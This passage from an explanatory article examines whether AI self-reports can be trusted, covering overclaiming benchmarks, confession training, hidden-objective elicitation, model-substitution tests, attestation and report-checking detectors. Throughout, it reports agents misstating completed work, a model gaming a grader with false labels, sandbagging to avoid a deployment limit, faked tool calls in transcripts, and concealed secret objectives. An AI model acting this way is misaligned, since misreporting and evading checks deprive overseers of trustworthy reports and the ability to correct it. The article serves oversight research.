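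OpenAI also removed the images from a set of questions about images. o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations typical of ChatGPT traffic, the rate of deceptive responses fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The rate fell by about 90% on the image test but only 56% in ordinary use, perhaps because the image test more closely resembles the impossible tasks used in training. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so neither figure isolates the effect of that training.

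GPT-5 did worse than o3 on at least one test. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a task in which the system prompt set a goal that the model could serve by reporting a false value. GPT-5 did so in 3% of runs, and in 21% when the prompt strongly emphasized the goal. The figures for o3 were 0% and 1%, although o3 was more deceptive on average across all of Apollo's tests.

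Smyth and colleagues point out that GPT-5.6 models, released after the remedy, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. In OverclaimBench, the rate for the other companies' models was about 75%.

This doesn't show that the remedy had no effect. OverclaimBench did not include o3 or a version of GPT-5.6 trained without the remedy, so there is no baseline. The 93.6% figure also excludes reviews in which the agent opened every file, so it would not reflect any increase in how often models finished the work. The GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 68% of their 300 runs. The reviews were also tedious but possible, whereas the remedy used impossible tasks. A model could learn to admit that a tool is missing without learning to admit that it skipped 85 files.

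The result does show that the remedy was not enough for this kind of work, and OpenAI's own tests support this. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will misrepresent finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI based this prediction on having the new model continue past conversations, and did not correct for the number of behaviours it compared. But Sol sometimes overclaimed success as a coding agent. It once changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was false. When someone challenged the claim, Sol found that the script had been given the expected answer. Even on tests with broken tools or impossible coding tasks, its final answers sometimes presented unverified work as complete.

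### Asking for evidence

Asking human witnesses directly about the source of a memory can help them. Smyth and colleagues did something similar in OverclaimBench by prompting agents to report how they had scoped their reviews, yet most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. The study didn't run the same tasks without that request, so it can't rule out that the request helped somewhat.

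The wording of a question can matter more when a model predicts its own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the correlation between predictions and behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.22 when researchers asked the model in which of two situations it would show a behaviour more, which doesn't require it to put a figure on its own bad behaviour. But asking about AI assistants in general gave a correlation of 0.16, so most of the improvement probably came from general knowledge about AI.

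A stricter prompt could require an agent to cite a line of its transcript for every claim, or to reread the transcript before reporting. For the agent that called its new code "deployed and healthy", the cited line would have shown that the health check had tested an older version. This would help less with omissions, because the transcript doesn't record which files an agent didn't open. The agent would have to compare the files it opened with a full list. It could also cite a real line that doesn't support its claim, as models do with web pages.

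It is still unclear whether such a rule would make final reports more accurate. Smyth and colleagues cite software that links agents' claims to supporting evidence, but it checks a report after the agent has written it. A method from OpenAI comes closer to changing the report itself. It trains models to go through their instructions one at a time and give evidence about each.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a report that the model writes separately from its answer. Training works as follows:

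1. The model answers the user, and the usual graders score the answer for qualities such as correctness, style and safety.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.
4. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty, looking at whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered.
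5. That score affects only the training of the confession. Admitting a violation can't lower the reward for the answer.

The grader judges the evidence in the confession, so developers can use the method on ordinary training tasks without first determining whether the model broke a rule.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess was 4.4%. OpenAI defines this as a share of all answers, not of violations. If the model broke an instruction in 20% of its answers, it would have failed to confess 22% of the violations. If it also never confessed falsely, knowing that it had confessed to nothing would still reduce the chance that an answer contained a violation from 20% to about 5%.

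In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, which the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to put labels such as "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the grader increasingly accepted the false labels. Yet the model's confessions became more accurate during training and eventually disclosed nearly all of its failures.

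OpenAI found that almost all the missed violations came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't detected its mistake. This limits what confessions can do for other kinds of self-report, because a model that wrongly identifies itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet won't confess the error if it hasn't detected it.

In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to state that it had broken an instruction, rather than just say it was unsure.

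The results seemed to get worse on one test, which told the model that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. The model often admitted giving wrong answers on purpose but didn't say it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues treat most of these cases as borderline, but the missing motive is the most important part for anyone trying to understand the model.

They also gave confessions to a monitoring program that tried to detect what had influenced an answer. In many cases the program did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning, although confessions helped in some. The tests mostly concerned hints and biases, which a confession about broken instructions is unlikely to mention. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer honestly but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

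### Admitting hidden objectives

Training a model to admit small errors can also make it reveal much larger secrets. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the assistant gave a wrong answer. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replied honestly.

The researchers tested the model on four much longer tasks, in which the system prompt gave it an objective and told it to keep this secret. In one, it had to plan a day trip for the user while secretly sending the user's location to an outside email address. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective. The retrained model nearly always did, and it falsely claimed to have one in no more than 1% of cases. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details,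 depending on the task.

Two variations of the training help explain why it carried over so far. In the first, the researchers supplied the wrong answers and trained the model to admit them but not to produce them. The model then revealed no details of its hidden objectives. In the second, they used difficult questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training the model to call that answer false, in line with the answer key, removed most of the benefit, while training it to stand by the answer it believed restored much of the benefit. The model seems to have learned to report what it believes, so the training shouldn't be expected to correct false beliefs.

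The admissions also concerned the model's instructions rather than its actions. An admission counted as correct whether or not the model had completed the hidden objective, which it did in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. The training didn't make the model less likely to carry out the objective. However, when a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the trained model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of its honesty may therefore have come from ignoring the instruction to keep the objective secret, although Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause. They also warn that the results may not apply to objectives that a model acquired in training and can't put into words.

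Asking a multiple-choice question before more open ones worked better than starting with an open question, which led to more denials. The researchers also tried prefilling the start of Claude Sonnet 4's answer with words such as "My secret objective is", without any extra training. This drew out every detail when Claude had no cover story. When they gave it an innocent one, it mentioned the cover story in at least 97% of trials, and the share of true details fell by 40% to 48% in three of the four tasks.

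Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented preferences of its grader, such as a liking for irrelevant population figures, and to deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues added a small set of extra weights that they switched on only after the model had answered. With these weights on, the model reviewed its answer.

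The best version flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a preference and correctly passed 95.3% of the others. Without the extra weights, the model reported none of the exploiting answers. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which had never learned about the invented preferences, caught 46.1% of them. The reviewer evidently used information in the altered model's weights that wasn't in the text. It may have been using what it had learned about the grader, so this isn't clear evidence that it could observe how it had produced the answer. A version that gave the reviewer the model's original internal activity, unchanged by the extra weights, was less accurate overall.

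### When the report earns a reward

The main objection to all such training is that the judge can reward only reports that look honest, so a model might learn to satisfy the judge instead of telling the truth. Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction can solve overclaiming, because the pressure to appear successful is present throughout post-training.

OpenAI separates the reward for a confession from the reward for the behaviour it reports. Barak and colleagues compare confessing to calling a tip line, where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward from its bad behaviour.

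If the judge accepts half of false denials, honesty earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts more than half of honest admissions. That should be easy when the model can point to the line where it cheated, because the judge has to check only that line. Without that help, the judge might have to check the whole answer to find the problem.

The argument is weaker for subtle misconduct. Suppose the judge notices a manipulation only 1% of the time, but misunderstands an honest explanation of it 10% of the time. A denial then succeeds 99% of the time and an admission 90%, so training favours the denial. The model could also confess to a few trivial faults and leave out the serious one. The word-count experiment is encouraging, but a miscounted sentence is easy to verify once someone points it out.

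The same weights produce the answer and the confession, so training one can change the other even when the two are rewarded separately. Dietz and colleagues avoid part of this problem by turning their extra weights off while the model answers, so those weights can't affect the answer. But they trained the reviewer on reviews written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it could have learned that model's mistakes about what counts as misconduct.

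Letting the judge read the transcript would make false reports easier to catch, but it would also give agents a reason to tamper with the transcript. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI agents, into how OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Agents that expected the grader to read their transcripts tried ways to alter them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

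For now, the results support treating an admission as a strong reason to investigate. False admissions were rare in Li and colleagues' tests, and Dietz and colleagues' best reviewer wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of clean answers. A report with no admission is weaker evidence, because the model may not have noticed its mistake or may have learned that the judge wouldn't notice it.

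## Checking identity and conduct without asking the model

The metadata in an API response is usually a better guide to which model answered than the model's own statement, as the Haiku 4.5 example showed. But the provider's software writes the metadata, so the customer has to trust the provider, even if the metadata is digitally signed. A signature proves who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since, but as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, the record still comes from the company the customer is trying to check.

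Customers have more reason to doubt which model they are getting when they buy access through a reseller instead of the developer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the answers come from. They found that 187 research papers had used these services. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each of three resellers. Resellers can profit by running a cheaper model than the one they charge for, but technical faults can also lower scores, so the gap alone doesn't prove substitution.

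### Comparing answers with a reference model

A customer can look for substitution by comparing a service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this:

1. Choose some prompts, such as 25 passages from Wikipedia for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the service and ten from the trusted copy, with the same settings.
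3. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets of answers:

distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To see how large a distance chance can produce, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random many times and measure the distance each time. The tester reports a difference if fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a distance as large as the one between the original sets.

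Gao and colleagues' test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against changes such as quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. They then tested 31 commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. If all 31 had used those weights unchanged, the test should have flagged only one or two.

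Quantization, a hidden watermark or a badly implemented setting can also cause a difference in output, so a difference doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a changed system prompt can look like substitution too. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned off random word choice and sent 100 questions to several services and to local copies of the same models, and the answers never matched exactly.

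Cai and colleagues also tested ways a dishonest provider could avoid detection. When a quantized model supplied only 20% of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no more often than it gave false alarms. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions, including "What model are you?", and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that makes this harder by using ordinary questions and asking each one only once.

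A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), allows for honest differences in settings. It starts by measuring how surprising each answer is to the advertised model:

z = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) ÷ √(Σ*σₜ²*)

Here *sₜ* is the surprise of each token, which is high when the model gave the token a low probability. *Hₜ* is the entropy, or average surprise over the possible tokens at that point, and *σₜ²* is the variance of the surprise. A typical answer scores near 0, and a score above 3 is rare. An honest provider's choice of settings tends to shift all the scores together, while occasional substitution leaves a few answers with very high scores. The test therefore finds the temperature setting that brings the scores closest to zero overall, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The tester compares this count with the counts the genuine model produces under 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

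The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 services that appeared honest. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test detected no cases of 10% substitution when it was set to tolerate the same honest configurations.

Detection still depends on details that an auditor may not know, such as who serves the substitute model. In one setting, the researchers replaced some answers from Qwen3.8-27B with answers from its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B. When the older model's answers came from an independent provider, *API-TAIL* detected 10% substitution 69% of the time. When they came from the developer's own platform, it never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

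*API-TAIL* also requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT. For those models, outsiders can only compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API, or compare that API's current answers with its past ones. A difference from past answers would show that something had changed, but agreement wouldn't prove that the developer had been running the advertised model all along.

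Zhang and colleagues used the developers' APIs to check eight models at each of three resellers. They sent a fixed set of questions and matched the answers against a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. On services whose real model they knew, the method wrongly flagged 3% of correctly advertised models and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, checking 24 correctly advertised models would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

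Some of the 11 failures are more suspicious than others. Four matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, which a reseller has little financial reason to supply. These may be test errors, which would mean the test's error rate was higher than in the controlled trial. Others are easier to explain by a reseller's desire for profit, such as the GPT-4o mini service whose answers most resembled those of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B.

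Passing a test is also weak evidence that a service is faithful. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, despite doing so badly on the medical questions. Gao and colleagues' test detected no difference between these services and Google's on maths problems, but flagged all three on two sets of harmful requests. A reseller can also change the model after passing.

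For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model calls rather than the text it writes. It detected the substitution of one model version for another in all 630 pairs tested. Its practical value also depends on how rarely it flags services that are running the model they claim to run.

### Proving which software ran

Hardware can provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model's outputs. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the server's operating system can't read or change. When software starts there, the hardware computes a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. In a step called attestation, the hardware then signs a report containing the digest, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a customer can send a new random number to be included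 in the report, which shows that the report was produced after the customer's request.

Current Nvidia systems extend this protection to the graphics processors that run large models, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The developer can keep the weights secret. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), the hardware attests to an open-source server program, which computes the digest of the secret weights and adds it to the signed report. Replacing the weights would change the digest, even if the system prompt still gave the old name.

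The customer still needs to know which digest belongs to which model. Anyone can compute the digest of an open model's weights, but only Anthropic could say which digest belongs to Opus 5. *Attestable Audit* suggests a partial solution, in which an auditing program tests the secret weights and certifies that the model with that digest has a certain property, such as a benchmark score.

Attestation also proves only which code is running, and that code could send some requests to another model, so someone has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the attested program. Speed is less of an obstacle. When Cai and colleagues sent a small Llama model 64 requests at a time, this protection cut the total output by 2.88% and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds.

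Hardware attestations can be forged. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue and Georgia Tech placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys used to sign attestations. An attacker with those keys can run AI software outside the protected environment while appearing to run it inside. The attack, called TEE.fail, requires physical access to the server. Most outside hackers lack that access, but a provider that runs its own data centre has it for every machine its customers want to check.

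Cryptographic proofs avoid trusting the hardware. In Song's system, the provider publishes a code that commits it to particular weights, hidden prompts and settings without revealing them. After each answer, it proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation match the commitment. If a share *σ* of the computation is wrong, the chance that *k* random checks catch it is:

1 − (1 − *σ*)*ᵏ*

If half the computation is wrong, 20 checks all miss the errors about once in a million times. Song's system uses many more checks because a dishonest provider could try repeatedly and keep only a proof that passes.

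At the default setting, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, without breaching the guarantee. Lowering the limit to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work to produce. Producing them is already slow, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Checking a proof of the same size can take about 10 milliseconds. As with attestation, someone must also connect the published code to a model's name.

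### Tracing a text to its source

A watermark can help show where a text came from without asking a model whether it wrote it. In a common design from Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), a secret rule picks out part of the vocabulary before each token, and the software makes the tokens in that part slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but someone who knows the rule can count the favoured tokens. If the rule favours half of the vocabulary, a text of *n* tokens gets the score:

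z = (number of favoured tokens − *n*/2) ÷ √(*n*/4)

Ordinary text should score near 0. If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, the score is about 4.2, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. The method works less well on short texts and texts that allow little choice of words. Rewriting a text can remove the watermark, so the absence of one doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

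A watermark identifies whoever applied it, but not always the model. Cai and colleagues note that a provider may use one watermark for several models, and Gao and colleagues note that a hosting company may add its own watermark to another developer's model.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a form that machines can detect. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out a voluntary way to comply. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that companies that sign it commit to providing a detection tool. These rules mainly concern whether AI produced the content, rather than which model did.

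According to the law firm PLMJ, the code lists signed, time-stamped metadata and hidden watermarks among its options, and treats logging as better suited to text than to images or sound, but not sufficient alone. Metadata is easily lost when someone copies text out of a file, but a log stays with the provider, which could search it for a pasted essay. A long exact match would be far better evidence than a model's yes-or-no answer. However, the provider would have to store customers' conversations, and even light editing could prevent a match.

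### Checking what an agent did

The transcript is the most direct record of an agent's actions, provided the agent can't change it. Since some agents have tampered with transcripts they expected a grader to read, software outside the agent's control should write the transcript.

Even an accurate transcript contains only what the agent's commands returned. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a program to check code for errors but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The remaining line showed that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. Running the program again and reading its full output could have caught the error.

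Comparing files before and after a task shows what changed, whatever the agent says, but not whether the change achieved its purpose. In one case, an agent merged two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". The transcript showed a successful upload and the new code existed, so an inspector would have had to check the copy the user wanted changed to find the error.

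Rerunning the tests shows whether the code passes them now. It gives little assurance if the agent can edit the tests, since it could remove one that fails. A reviewer should therefore keep a separate copy of the tests.

Checking every claim by hand takes time, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra. It reads an agent's report and transcript, picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the record and gives its evidence. Its instructions draw on the kinds of error the team had found in earlier reports. For comparison, the team gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

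They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that a method catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims, so the more common faithful claims don't dominate the result. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

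| Measure | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Recall of unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision of alarms | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims caught, of about 484 | 421 | 289 |
| False alarms, of about 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |

FaithDetector caught more unfaithful claims than the plain request did, with fewer false alarms. Its sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) was about 3.1, compared with 2.0 for the plain request. For example, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged this claim, which the plain request missed.

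Some of FaithDetector's false alarms come from requiring too much proof. One agent reported that an installation command had created a particular file, which that command normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

The comparison doesn't show which part of FaithDetector's design helped, because the plain request also lacked its structured procedure. Yang and colleagues caution that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. Checking claims one by one also does little to catch omissions, because a report that never mentions the skipped files may contain no false claim about them.

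Developers could use such a detector in training, but agents might learn to evade it. Penalising only false claims could also teach agents to say less. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. Only the accurate report should score highly for honesty.

### What a report without an admission is worth

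Readers can use OverclaimBench's results to estimate how much an agent's report should change their minds. The agent opened every file in 366 of the 1,140 runs, so a reader who hasn't seen the report should put the chance of a complete review at 32.1%. In another 152 runs, the agent left files unopened and admitted it.

Smyth and colleagues looked for admissions only in the incomplete runs. Suppose that no agent that opened every file reported a gap. The 988 reports without an admission then include all 366 complete reviews, and Bayes' rule gives:

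P(complete | no admission) = 366 ÷ (1,140 − 152) = 366 ÷ 988 ≈ 37.0%

A report that mentions no gap therefore raises the chance that the review was complete by only about five percentage points, while an admitted gap reduces it to zero.

The second result depends heavily on the assumption. Some agents opened every file but read only part of each, and an honest one might have admitted it. If a tenth of the complete runs contained such an admission, a report without one would imply a 34.6% chance that the agent had opened every file. A report with one would imply about an 81% chance that the agent had not opened every file, instead of certainty.

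An agent's explicit claim that its review was complete is also weak evidence. Agents made that claim falsely in 409 runs. Even if every agent that opened all the files had also made it, the claim would be true in only 366 of 775 cases, or 47.2%.

The value of a report depends on the model, as these figures show under the original assumption.

| Model | Chance of a complete review before reading the report | Chance if the report admits no gap |
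|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 52% |
| All models | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 22.7% |

Luna's output almost never mentions a gap, so the lack of a mention is almost no evidence that there isn't one. That lack is stronger evidence with Opus 5, whose output mentions gaps more often.

OverclaimBench uses unusually tedious tasks, and agents probably finish a larger share of ordinary ones. If they completed 90% of easier reviews and admitted gaps as often as in the benchmark, a report without an admission would raise the chance that the review was complete from 90% to about 92%. The reader could be fairly confident, but almost entirely because agents usually complete such reviews.

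### When oversight can use a self-report

Self-reports are most useful when they are cheap to check. Suppose a reviewer needs to find a fault, and the agent says where it is. Checking that place costs *c*, searching without help costs *C*, and the agent is right with probability *r*. If the agent is wrong, the reviewer still has to do the full search, so following the tip saves time on average when:

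*c* + (1 − *r*) × *C* < *C*, or *c* < *r* × *C*

If checking an agent's tip takes one minute and searching without it takes an hour, the tip is worth checking even if it has only a one in 50 chance of being right. The reviewer doesn't have to trust the agent, because the evidence is what they find when they check.

A report can also be credible when it goes against what training rewards. Rewarding apparent success can encourage an agent to falsely claim it completed a task, but gives it no similar reason to invent a failure. This argument is weaker when developers reward admissions, as OpenAI does with confessions, because the agent could then gain from a false admission. An admission's value as evidence would then depend more on how well the grader detects false ones.

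Self-reports can also help an inspector decide where to look. A random selection of 100 OverclaimBench runs would include about 68 incomplete reviews. Under the earlier assumption, if the inspector chose only runs with an admission, all 100 would be incomplete. Some inspections should still be random, because an inspector who only checked runs with an admission would never examine the 622 incomplete reviews without one, and agents trained on the results might learn that they can avoid inspection by admitting nothing.

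A self-report shouldn't be the only evidence of which model ran. A reseller can put any name in the system prompt, or pass questions about identity to the genuine model. A company that has to prove which model made a decision needs records it can trust, and attestation if it doesn't trust the provider.

An agent's report shouldn't be the only evidence of what it did, especially before someone releases code or relies on a security review. The report is even weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. On OverclaimBench, about 63% of the reports in which the agent admitted no problem came from incomplete reviews.

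The best reason to still collect self-reports is that they may be the only evidence on some questions. For example, a transcript may not show that an agent saw two ways to read an instruction and picked one, and a model may have an objective that it hasn't yet acted on. Although the model's answers may be unreliable, an admission can alert people to a problem they had no other reason to look for.

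Nobody can check such answers directly, so it is hard to know how far to trust them. Researchers can create similar cases where they know the truth, as in the experiments with secret objectives, and good results there would justify some confidence.

Asking for a report can also make deception easier to detect. In 213 of the OverclaimBench runs, the agent neither mentioned the files it had skipped nor explicitly claimed to have read everything. If the user had required a list of unopened files, the agent would have had to admit skipping them or give a false list, and a program could have checked that list against the transcript.

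The main danger is that a reassuring report will lead people to check less. An organisation can reduce that risk by setting the number of inspections before it reads the reports, then raising that number if there are admissions but not lowering it if the reports are clean.
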